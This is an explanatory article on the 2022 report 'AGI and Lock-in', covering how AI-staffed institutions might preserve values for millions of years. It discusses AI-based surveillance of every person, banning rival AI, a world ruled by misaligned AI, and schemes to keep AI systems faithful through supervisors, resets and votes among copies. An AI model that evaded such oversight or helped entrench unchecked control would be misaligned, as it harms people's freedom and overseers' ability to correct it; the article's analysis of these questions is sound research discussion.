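# "AGI and Lock-in": Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman on institutions that AI could preserve for millions of years

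## What the report claims and what it means by lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is a report of about forty pages on how long a society could keep its values fixed once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The report belongs to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. An old difficulty for this view is that most of what anyone does seems to fade within a few centuries. Rulers die, their heirs want other things, neighbours invade, and new technologies upset old arrangements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. People who wished to could then build an institution, staffed by AI systems, that would pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years and possibly for trillions. Their thesis is about technical feasibility,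 and they say much less about whether anyone would or should build such an institution.

### Origin

The report began as some fifty pages of notes that Riedel, a physicist, wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, partly with input from Shulman. Riedel's *Value lock-in notes*, which he put on his website in July 2021, already contained the central idea that once machines can do almost every task at least as well as humans, a stable, goal-directed AI could fix its own goals permanently, and those goals might then largely determine what happens in the accessible universe.

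Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was relying on these notes at the time. In a series of essays, he had argued that this could be the most important century in human history because AI may soon transform the world. Part of his case was that the societies that emerge from that change might stay stable for billions of years. In 2021 he named this part as one of the two weakest points of the series. He had treated it only briefly, and no thorough technical report supported it. He thought most of his argument would hold without it, since people living now would still have the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He also thought better technology would not obviously remove one cause of change, attack from outside. But even endless military competition might have a predictable result, he thought, with the most ambitious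 and aggressive digital beings filling most of the galaxy.

The philosopher William MacAskill pushed for the notes to be finished because he wanted to cite a completed version in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism. Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters in early 2023 that Riedel had no time to finish the work, but that he and Shulman were happy to be co-authors if somebody else wrote the public version. Finnveden did most of that writing as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became lead author, while Shulman supplied many of the ideas. The PDF is dated October 2022, and Finnveden's author page at Forethought, the research organisation that hosts the report, gives the day as 8 October. A version of *AGI and lock-in* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022.

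### Five pictures of the future and three assertions

Finnveden and colleagues open with five things a person might believe about the next millions or trillions of years of intelligent life:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- **B.** Darwinian selection will carry intelligent life across the stars and push it quickly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably bring intelligent beings to some particular higher goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
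- **D.** The choices of intelligent beings are so deeply uncertain that nobody, at any point, will be able to predict the thousand years that follow.
- **E.** Civilisation could fix many of its features for millions or trillions of years, and could fix them in many different shapes, so that its long-run behaviour depends on early events.

Under A, B and C, the ending is more or less settled already, and under D it never will be. "AGI and Lock-in" defends E, on which important features of the future are open now but could be settled fairly soon, relative to the trillions of years that life might last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think D is unlikely. They grant that someone could reasonably argue for the end states in A, B or C, and E does not strictly rule these out. For example, it might be feasible to stabilise society in a hundred different forms even if strong pressures carried it towards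 extinction, so an argument that extinction is probable does not refute E. Finnveden told Future Matters that holding any of the first four views requires confidence about how things will go (for D, confidence that nobody can ever be sure), whereas E requires only that a fairly wide range of futures be possible now.

The case for E rests on three assertions, all of them conditional on AGI:

1. It will be possible to preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future with no loss of information.
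2. With enough investment, people could develop AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue such values, competently and faithfully, until something external stopped them or the values themselves called for a halt.
3. If the great majority of economic and military powers joined in founding an institution of this kind, and equipped it to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

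Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a wide range of values in mind. An institution might exist to ensure that future decisions are democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, to make sure that people revere a particular religion, or to do whatever some group of humans would have wanted.

Finnveden said in the interview that the third assertion basically follows from the other two. But it also requires that natural disasters and hostile actors be unable to end the institution, because the second assertion allows the institution to run only until an outside force ends it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give separate arguments on both threats. The third assertion also assumes an enormous political agreement. That is legitimate in a claim about what would be feasible if the powers agreed, but the agreement is much of what makes the scenario hard to imagine.

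### The definitions

Finnveden and colleagues use "AGI" to mean AI good enough that one could build a system able to perform all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The relevant tasks are those an institution depends on to survive and do its work. The ability to do all cognitive tasks and all economically important robotic ones would be sufficient, but AI well below human level in some areas might also be enough. They do not assume superintelligence, because they think human-level intelligence is better understood and is enough for the argument, though Finnveden expects the first real AGI to be far better than humans at most things. They also do not claim that lasting institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived, because AI with the right stabilising properties might take longer to develop. They consider only technology that well-funded actors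 could reasonably be expected to produce if they wanted stability and paid for it, which is a stricter standard than technology that is merely conceivable.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call something *stable* if it is very likely to persist for a very long time. It can be stable against some causes of change but not others. *Lock-in* is an event that significantly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Before it, there is notable uncertainty; afterward, far fewer outcomes have a non-negligible probability. Finnveden explained to Future Matters that this is roughly the uncertainty of a highly informed, reasonable observer, so a feature does not become locked in just because someone is convinced that it is.

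Suppose that a world has just developed AGI and has not settled how to govern itself. A well-informed observer predicts how this world will make collective decisions a million years later, giving 40% to democratic voting, 35% to rule by a small group and the rest to other arrangements. The leading powers then found an institution whose AI systems enforce voting and aim to keep doing so, and the observer's figure for voting rises to 97%. The founding locked in voting but nothing else, since the voters may rewrite every law and the observer may have no idea what the laws will be. If the observer had put voting at 97% all along, the founding would have locked in nothing, because lock-in by definition requires a fall in uncertainty.

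*Global value lock-in* is a special case. It happens when powerful actors who might have ended up adopting many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside that set. A world in which AI systems enforced one creed and nobody else had power would meet this condition. The voting world does not, so long as its voters hold real power and might come to want anything. Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but "AGI and Lock-in" also uses the term for shorter periods that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. Values that held for a billion years, until Earth's descendants met an alien civilisation, would count.

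Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The voting world shows why "AGI and Lock-in" does not use this definition. The AI systems there have the weapons and administrative control to abolish voting tomorrow, but they never will, because their makers gave them no wish to. Change is easy if the AI systems count as agents with options, but almost impossible if they count as part of the machinery that constrains everyone else. Ord's definition requires choosing between these descriptions, and the choice is arbitrary when people can design the agents who hold power. A definition based on probability avoids the choice, because what the AI systems could do matters only so far as it affects what they are likely to do.

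This neutrality has a drawback, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. The observer's figures would be the same whether the founders had picked voting in one afternoon or after three centuries of argument, so the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind. Finnveden gave Future Matters the extreme case of a very democratic and open-minded people who have already worked through every argument they could think of and are therefore unlikely to change course. They count as locked in because their future is predictable. He concluded that the definition is inadequate for telling good futures from bad ones, and that later work would need finer categories of stability and governance. The neutral definition seems right for a question about feasibility, but "lock-in"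 here does not imply tyranny or catastrophe, although the word easily suggests both.

### How sure the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident in some parts of their argument than in others. The claims about preserving information and preventing disruption, which rest on digital error correction, backup copies and the enforcement power of a dominant institution, "seem solid" to them. They are less certain that AI systems would carry out the intended values loyally and keep doing so without value drift, meaning unintended change in what the systems are trying to achieve. They have many reasons to think that AI systems could have more stable values than humans, and they know of no particular credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution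 could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. The overall case depends on all of these claims, so it can be no stronger than the claims about loyalty and drift.

Finnveden and colleagues are also less confident about longer periods. They are surest that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. If it gave up economic growth and technological progress, it would face few new situations and have little reason to change its values. It couldn't do this forever, because the expanding Sun will end life on Earth in a few billion years. To last longer, it would need space travel, which requires much more technology. It might meet aliens, who could be stronger than it is. It would also be exposed to physical events that nobody can now foresee, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically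 for only a few hundred years.

The authors think aliens are the most likely of these to disrupt an otherwise stable order. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They also make a weaker but more robust claim, that the subjective probability that such a society is feasible should be at least 20%. Both estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and they concern whether such a society is possible, not whether it will exist.

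"AGI and Lock-in" does not argue that the future is necessarily very contingent from where we stand today. Perhaps almost nobody would create an ultra-stable institution with a goal that they themselves could not later revise, and perhaps most people would arrive at similar ideas of the good after thinking for long enough. This disclaimer is more careful than picture E and slightly at odds with it. Picture E infers that the long run depends on early events because many stable outcomes are possible, but that does not follow if nobody creates such an institution, or if everyone who does chooses the same goal.

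Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the all-powerful institution in their scenario to show that extreme stability is feasible in at least one set of circumstances. They do not argue that stability would require great deliberate effort. The world's values might also settle by default under a combination of conditions they call "not very unlikely": all major technologies have been invented, humans no longer die of old age, there is a cheap and reliable way to align AI with any goal, and AI systems are equally capable whatever their final goals. Showing that no world government will ever form would therefore answer only one version of the argument.

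### Reception

The Effective Altruism Forum curated the post, which marks it for readers' special attention. The person who curated it said the topic had been a weak point in the discussion of the most important century, much as Karnofsky had. The founder of Formation Research, which studies lock-in risks, has called the report the most detailed on the subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes it in a footnote as the best extended discussion of lock-in.

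In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), MacAskill calls the report's definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he finds the term itself awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, which leaves out rulers who could change society but never choose to. Defining lock-in as the persistence of some state does not work well either. A society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, or a single event might settle where things end up without freezing anything at once. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence, its system of government might later change dramatically, yet which of the two had won could still affect the value of the future. The report's definition covers such cases, but only by making lock-in a matter of degree, since there is no sharp line for how much uncertainty is "notable"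 or how large a reduction is "significant".

MacAskill therefore prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* for effects that could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change its expected value. The report's definition of lock-in lacks the third condition. A lasting choice between two equally good calendars would be lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues but not persistent path-dependence for MacAskill.

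Much of this praise comes from a small circle. MacAskill had asked for the report to be written, and Forethought's author page for Finnveden lists him as a research affiliate and includes the report among his articles.

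## How the institution would survive damage, disasters and opponents

To last for millions of years, an institution would have to keep an exact record of its purpose, survive natural disasters and defeat anyone who tried to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their case solid, but their argument about defeating opponents assumes that the institution can already produce as many AI systems as it wants, all of which share its goals and will continue to do so. Their arguments about storing the record and surviving natural disasters depend much less on this assumption.

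### Storing values in minds

A written text is of limited use for questions that its authors did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. Its authors still influence the world more than people who lived before writing do, but they did not write down enough of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates.

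If engineers learn to make whole-brain emulations, which are working digital copies of particular human brains, the founders of an institution could leave copies of themselves for later generations to question in any detail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think emulation may well follow soon after AGI, but their argument does not depend on it. The founders could instead spend a long time discussing edge cases with an AI system, and leave it enough data about themselves to predict what they would have said. An institution that exists to protect democracy could then ask this system whether an election is fair when most voters take advice from the same AI program. Good storage would keep the same mind available, but its answer might still differ from the one the founders would have given, which is a problem of loyalty and drift. This approach also does not suit every set of values, since some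 people would object to locking in their values at all.

### Error correction

Hardware makes occasional random errors, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance is about 0.001%. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

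Error-correcting codes do the same job as repeating every bit, but with less storage. A code adds check bits, each of which depends on many bits of data. A damaged bit makes several checks fail, and the pattern of failures shows where the damage is. The noisy-channel theorem gives the minimum storage needed. Every storage medium has a capacity, which is the amount of information each stored bit can reliably carry despite the noise. As long as the amount of data per stored bit is below this capacity, a long enough code can make the probability of error as small as one likes, and the total storage is only a constant multiple of the data. For example, a medium that flips one bit in ten at random has a capacity of about 0.53, so about 1.9 stored bits for each bit of data are enough in principle. The theorem does not show how to construct such codes, but the best existing ones come close to the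 limit.

Computation is harder to protect, because one wrong intermediate result can spoil everything that follows. The basic method is to break a computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common output. Suppose a computation has *w* operations and the institution accepts only a small, fixed chance of an error anywhere in it. Each operation may then fail with a probability of at most roughly that chance divided by *w*. Since extra copies reduce the failure rate exponentially, the number of copies only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, and the total work is proportional to *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion roughly doubles the number of copies needed for each operation. The step that selects the most common output can also fail, but engineers can design it so that this rarely affects a large share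 of the hardware at once.

These methods rely on discrete data and independent errors. The first assumption looks safe because almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers, and digital computers can simulate analogue ones to any desired precision. Error correction for quantum computers is less developed, but Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible reason why AGI would need a quantum computer. The second assumption is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for large ones such as a meteorite strike, which would destroy all of a computer's bits together. No code on that machine could recover them, so the institution would also need copies in distant places.

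### A petabyte for a billion years

In November 2022 the economist Philip Trammell pointed out to Finnveden and colleagues that, with any fixed amount of redundancy, errors become likely over a long enough period. He asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of an error.

Finnveden replied a month later. He assumed that people or machines service the hardware and copy the data to a new drive before the old one fails, because error correction cannot help if a drive is left untouched for a billion years and loses all its magnetism. He used an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, based on a published failure rate for computer memory, which is probably less reliable than long-term storage. He also assumed that the system resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day.

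| Copies of each bit | Chance per day that the majority fails | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of having survived |
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² | Almost every bit is safe, but a million or more errors remain in the petabyte |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ | The whole petabyte is intact with probability 99.99% |

Going from three copies to five matters because a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. With three copies, each bit has about a 2.5 in 10 billion chance of going wrong, which still means roughly two million errors in total.

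To guard against earthquakes and careless deletions, Finnveden added backups at five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, or about once in three years, and that someone notices and replaces the data within a day. The chance that all five sites fail on the same day is then 10⁻¹⁵, and the data has a 99.96% chance of surviving the billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

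Extending the period would take relatively little extra storage. By the same formulas, seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 times the storage of a single copy, would keep the petabyte for a trillion years with about the same reliability. The assumption that the sites fail independently is more doubtful. A war or a faulty software update could reach all of them on the same day, and the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ would then no longer apply. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply power and new drives. Finnveden accepted this because the purpose is to preserve a functioning institution, not an archive that outlasts it.

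Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that gave 96% of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful competitors. He suggested that even one with no rivals might accept some risk of drift to get ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden answered that keeping 25 copies of every bit would be a serious handicap, but that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, need this treatment. He also thought that random errors might themselves make a civilisation less competitive, as cancer harms an animal, if they split it into quarrelling factions. Finally, he said that a very rich institution could spare the extra storage, though he conceded that one that cared much less about the distant future might choose not to. His first answer seems enough to support the claim about feasibility, since an institution that stores a thousand petabytes and keeps 25 copies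 of one of them needs only 2.4% more storage.

### Natural disasters and the end of the Earth

The institution could rebuild after any local disaster if copies of its data, AI systems and equipment were spread across the Earth, so only global disasters would threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years would be only about 37%. A 90% chance of surviving ten million years would require a risk roughly a hundred times lower. The argument therefore holds only if an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one, and there are good reasons to expect this.

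Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they can throw up enough dust to darken the sky for years, which kills plants and then the animals that depend on them. AI systems do not need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but the one that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids are significantly rarer, and future technology could probably detect and deflect them. Pandemics would not affect machines. Computer viruses might in principle evolve without a designer, but biological evolution depends on copying errors, which digital error correction can almost eliminate.

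The Sun would eventually threaten an institution that stayed on Earth. Plants, animals and other complex life will die out in one to two billion years, and the Sun will probably swallow the Earth in seven or eight billion. Millions of years would be more than enough to reach other solar systems. An institution that wanted only to survive could settle a few nearby ones, where messages would take just a few years to arrive. If it spread across many galaxies, its distant parts could not consult each other, but each could carry the same error-corrected values and a procedure, agreed in advance, for settling differences if they met again. The economist Robin Hanson has described a different kind of colonisation, in which settlers vary and the fastest-spreading ones win. Which of these happens depends on whether the first expeditions' values are stable, which error correction alone cannot ensure.

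### Why past regimes fell

No state has lasted for anything like a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that states have fallen for reasons that might not apply in future. They discuss four such reasons, without claiming that the list is complete.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies defeated it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to invade or unsettle it. Such a government has been technically possible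 for only a short time, so the fact that none has formed yet is weak evidence about whether one will.

Ageing and death force rulers to hand over power, often to people with other ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The general importance of succession is unclear, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. AI systems would not age, and backups would protect them from assassins.

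A long-lived institution can still change its values. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* published two months before *AGI and Lock-in*, points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values greatly. Software does not die either, but programmers keep changing it and it decays. This is a good objection to inferring stable values from immortality, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not make that inference. They offer separate arguments against value drift.

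New technology has also changed what people value. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This process would stop at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented. New technology might stop mattering sooner, because it is unlikely to give a powerless faction enough of an advantage to defeat an institution that dominates everyone. But it could still bring an institution's aims into conflict. If an institution aims to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone, and an invention leads the population to want a different institution, it would have to give up one of those aims.

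Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, but loyal AI systems in the army and administration would do neither. Others succeed because the rebels are strong enough to defeat a loyal state, which would be impossible if the state had a large enough advantage in power.

Most of these replies assume either that one power has no rivals or that its AI systems have no other loyalties. They show that the historical record is weak evidence about a world that meets both conditions, and Finnveden and colleagues claim little more than that. Whether such a world will come about is a separate question. Hanson doubts that any single power will take over, and finds it easy to imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals. The report's third assertion avoids this dispute because it applies only if most of the world's powers agree to found the institution.

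### Watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues call an institution *dominant* if it has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal AI systems and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Such an institution could give every essential job, from commanding troops to generating electricity, to its own AI systems, so a general strike would not hurt it. Opponents would have to take active steps to harm it, and it could watch what they do.

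The most thorough way to guard against human opponents while leaving the population alive would be to assign each person an AI system that watches them constantly. Each system would be at least as effective as a loyal human guard. The guards would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot would probably require many suspicious steps, and the institution could learn from each failure it noticed. Disloyal AI systems would be harder to watch, because a guard might not understand the plans of a much more capable system. The institution might therefore have to own the best AI in the world, possibly by banning anything better.

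Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could afford all this. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which probably matches or exceeds the computing power of a human brain. They do not work out the total bill. A calculation made here, for eight billion people, gives the following figures:

| Price of computing | Cost per person per year | Cost for eight billion people |
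|---|---|---|
| 2022 price ($10 an hour) | $87,600 | $700 trillion |
| After a 6-fold fall | $14,600 | $117 trillion |
| After a 300-fold fall | $292 | $2.3 trillion |

The first total is several times the world's annual economic output. The other rows show the total if prices fall at the slowest or fastest rate per decade that the report takes from past trends. After two decades, the total would be about $19 trillion at the slowest rate and about $8 billion at the fastest.

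Prices have recently fallen more slowly than on either path. At the slow rate, the cost should have halved between 2022 and 2026. In August 2026 *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, listed the same type of machine at $11.80 an hour, which would put the bill at about $830 trillion. AWS charges different rates for different commitments, so the fairest comparison is between three-year contracts. These cost $11.57 an hour when the machine launched in 2020, according to Millman's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning*. By April 2026 they cost $9.37, according to Vantage's price-tracking page *p4d.24xlarge*, a fall of about a fifth in more than five years.

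Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more. AWS charged $41.53 an hour for eight H100 chips and $98.84 for eight B200s. To do the guard's job for the same cost as A100s, H100s would have to be 3.5 times as fast and B200s 8.4 times as fast. Strong demand explains part of the higher prices. AWS raised its prices for reserved AI chips by around 15% early in 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, and by about another 20% in July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

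Constant surveillance was therefore unaffordable in 2026, and the historical price trend supports the argument less than it seemed to in 2022. Rental prices are also a poor guide to the cost of expanding production so far. In 2022 there were enough chips for only a few million brain-sized models, and eight billion guards would need 64 billion A100s. But Finnveden and colleagues expect a world that already has AGI to be much richer, with cheaper computing and far more AI systems than humans, so that guarding everyone would take only a small part of its productive capacity. Their conclusion depends more on that expectation than on the hourly price of a chip.

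### How much control would be enough

Finnveden and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the institution might need far less surveillance than this. It might only have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for regions of space it does not yet govern, where they could build a rival civilisation out of its sight. A conventional army large enough to challenge it would be easy to notice. Weapons capable of worldwide destruction might be easier to hide, and preventing them might require extensive surveillance, but any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to do the same.

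Human dictatorships also censor ideas, because their soldiers and officials might come to believe them. An institution run by loyal AI systems would have little reason to, unless those systems were stable only if they were never exposed to certain arguments. It might also use a less capable kind of AI because that kind has more stable goals, and then it would need to stop anyone from inventing a better one. In either case, the population would not have to be powerless, because the institution could prevent revolutions while still letting people change the system by voting.

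Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main doubt about weapons concerns cybersecurity. In a highly centralised world, a hack might cause worldwide damage that it would not cause in a more divided one. This doubt also weakens the argument from redundancy. Identical copies of an AI system in a hundred cities protect an institution from earthquakes, because no single earthquake would hit them all. If the system has a security flaw, however, every copy has it, and an attacker who finds it can use it everywhere. The institution could run several different designs, but it would then have to keep each of them loyal.

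### Aliens

An alien civilisation could be at least as strong as the institution when they first met, and surveillance on Earth could not prevent that. If defending territory in space is much easier than attacking it, each side could keep what it holds, and the institution's values could remain locked in. If conquest is feasible, Finnveden and colleagues do not think anyone can predict the outcome. According to the models they consider best, it will probably take billions of years even to see another civilisation. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never face outside interference again.

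Hanson cited the same danger to argue that lock-in would not last "forever". Even if one power ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time, he wrote, it would face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby" aliens, his term for civilisations that expand rapidly and take over the space they reach. He was responding to MacAskill's book, which suggested that a ruling ideology could last as long as civilisation does.

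Hanson's objection is weaker against the report because the report claims only that an institution could last at least millions of years, and its definition of lock-in includes values that last only until such a meeting. The two sides also hardly disagree about the timing, since the estimate the report cites comes from an extension of the grabby aliens model. But the objection does count against the figure of trillions of years. An institution could last that long only if it met no stronger rival in the long period before the expansion of space isolates it, or if defence were easier than attack.

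## How its AI systems would be kept faithful to the original goals

An institution with accurate records, plenty of backups and no rivals would still fail if its AI systems came to pursue other goals. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that this can be prevented than they are about the rest of their case. Engineers would first have to build AI systems that share the institution's goals, and those systems would then have to keep the goals while learning about a changing world.

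### An easier alignment problem

Finnveden and colleagues require an aligned system to pursue its goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and to fail only by accident. It may run a power station badly, but it will never look for the way to do the most damage. An institution with enough backups can recover from nearly all accidents. The few it could not survive, such as a physics experiment that triggers vacuum decay, are rare enough that it can take special care to avoid them.

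The most direct way to give machines the founders' goals would be to emulate the founders' brains. But each copy might put its own happiness first, so the copies could come into conflict. Human values also drift a good deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think newly designed AI systems would give their makers more control. Designers could leave out the desires for survival, status and sex that distract human officials.

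Nobody knew how to align AI systems reliably in 2022, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite several arguments that alignment could be very difficult. They think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a system much smarter than its makers. The aligned systems would not have to match unaligned ones in cost or ability either, because a dominant institution could ban the unaligned ones. Its engineers could then spend years studying a single system before using it.

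The systems' values would also only need to be close enough to the founders' values. An AI system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can judge some borderline cases differently from its makers, as long as it stops every flagrant violation and rarely interferes with ordinary life. People who want their values to last might accept an AI system that mostly shares them, because the alternative is to pass control to one human generation after another and lose some of those values each time.

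However, an institution is free from competition only once it is dominant enough to ban rival AI. Until then, its founders may have to use whatever systems keep them competitive. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AGI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment, the most likely outcome is a world ruled by misaligned AI systems. They leave open whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

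The philosopher Michael Plant saw a conflict between the case for lock-in and the usual pessimism about AI. Commenting on the summary that Finnveden and colleagues posted on a forum, he pointed out that pessimists expect alignment to fail, whereas the case for lock-in assumes that it works. Pessimists also deny that people could simply turn a dangerous AGI off and on again, but the institution would prevent drift in roughly that way.

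Finnveden replied that the claim concerns what people could achieve with enough time and effort, and that pessimists tend to accept it. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky worries that they will have no such textbook and only one chance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) similarly distinguished between present and future, calling most current language models "pretty well aligned" but saying he was still very worried about later ones.

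Finnveden's reply resolves the contradiction about alignment but does not address switching the AI off. The easier version of the problem addresses that at least in part, since resetting is meant to keep loyal, human-level systems loyal. It would be little use against a hostile system that had already outwitted its makers.

### Why perfect storage does not prevent drift

Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured much of this flexibility. Humans pursue things that tended to lead to descendants rather than aiming directly at having them, and the best mix of those things varies with age and circumstances. If an AI system explicitly aimed at almost exactly what its training rewarded, training would favour flexible aims much less.

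Learning is harder to deal with than hardware errors. Error correction guarantees that the hardware stores and processes new information correctly, but the system's values can still change as a result of what it learns. Suppose the founders build an institution to preserve democracy. Thousands of years later, engineers invent an implant that joins people's thoughts, and a million citizens use it to think and vote as one. The founders never considered whether such a group should have one vote or a million. An AI system must learn what the implant does before it can answer, and what it learns may alter what it means by "voter".

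How likely an AI system is to keep its original goals depends on where it stores them. Human goals seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought rather than stored separately. If an AGI's goals are spread out in the same way, nobody can be confident that updating one part of the system will leave them unchanged. Goals also refer to concepts, and when a system revises its picture of the world, an old concept may no longer match anything. This problem is known as an *ontological crisis*.

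Jim Buhler, another commenter, raised the opposite case, in which a system's goals are cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Lock-in would then happen by default, unless the system valued uncertainty or being open to correction, so he asked why anyone would need a special institution. Finnveden agreed that people could then preserve the goals just by storing one "values-file" with enough redundancy, and that most of the discussion of drift would be irrelevant. He had mostly been imagining systems without such a file. But Finnveden concedes slightly too much, because a file that contains the words "preserve democracy" depends on what the system takes democracy to be, and that understanding may sit outside the file and change as the system learns.

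### Judges, supervisors and votes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore ask how an institution could stay faithful to its goals even if some of its AI systems drifted from them. Their first remedy is to preserve an AI judge exactly as the founders approved it. When the linked citizens demand a million votes, the institution starts a fresh copy of this judge, explains the implant and asks for a ruling. Nothing that happened in the intervening millennia can have corrupted the judge, but the briefing might. The judge may allow one vote if the briefing dwells on the group's shared thoughts, or a million if it stresses each member's freedom to leave.

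The institution could test whether a verdict depends on the order of the arguments by starting many copies of an AI system and giving each one the arguments in a different order. The copies could then compare verdicts and advise on how to brief further copies. If the verdict depended on which argument came first, the copies would regard it as arbitrary. Finnveden and colleagues think this procedure would remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all. It also cannot reveal a mistake that every copy makes regardless of how it is briefed, since all the copies start out as the same mind.

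Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour having one central source interpret the goals, with all other AI systems trying to do what it would want. Supervisors could then check whether a system correctly predicts the central source's rulings and tries to follow them, which is easier than checking its grasp of democracy as a whole. A system that met an unfamiliar case would consult the central source. Because a single source would be a single point of failure, the institution might keep several and settle their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling.

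The institution could reset its vote-counting systems to a tested state after every election. Frequent resets stop small changes from building up and let testers concentrate on short stretches of experience. They do not suit work that takes years, such as research on the implant. For such work, the institution could find the smallest set of changes that gives a trusted system the necessary skills, test the result, and have copies with less knowledge of the subject approve each new idea.

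Suppose that after ten years of study a researcher concludes that linked groups are wiser than individuals and deserve extra votes. A supervisor that hasn't done that study may recognise at once that the founders wanted equal votes. Supervisors don't need to understand everything the researcher does, as long as they can block anything catastrophic. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that brief summaries can easily make good decisions sound terrible. A supervisor therefore needs either a strict standard for a faithful summary or a very high bar for overruling someone better informed. Another risk is that supervisors could approve a long series of steps that each look harmless.

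Majority votes among copies of an AI can correct random drift from the original goals, just as they correct random hardware errors. But if one misleading argument has a 5% chance of persuading every copy at once, the vote still goes wrong 5% of the time. Voting also works badly when a question has countless possible answers, so a few systems would propose plans and the majority would decide which were safe.

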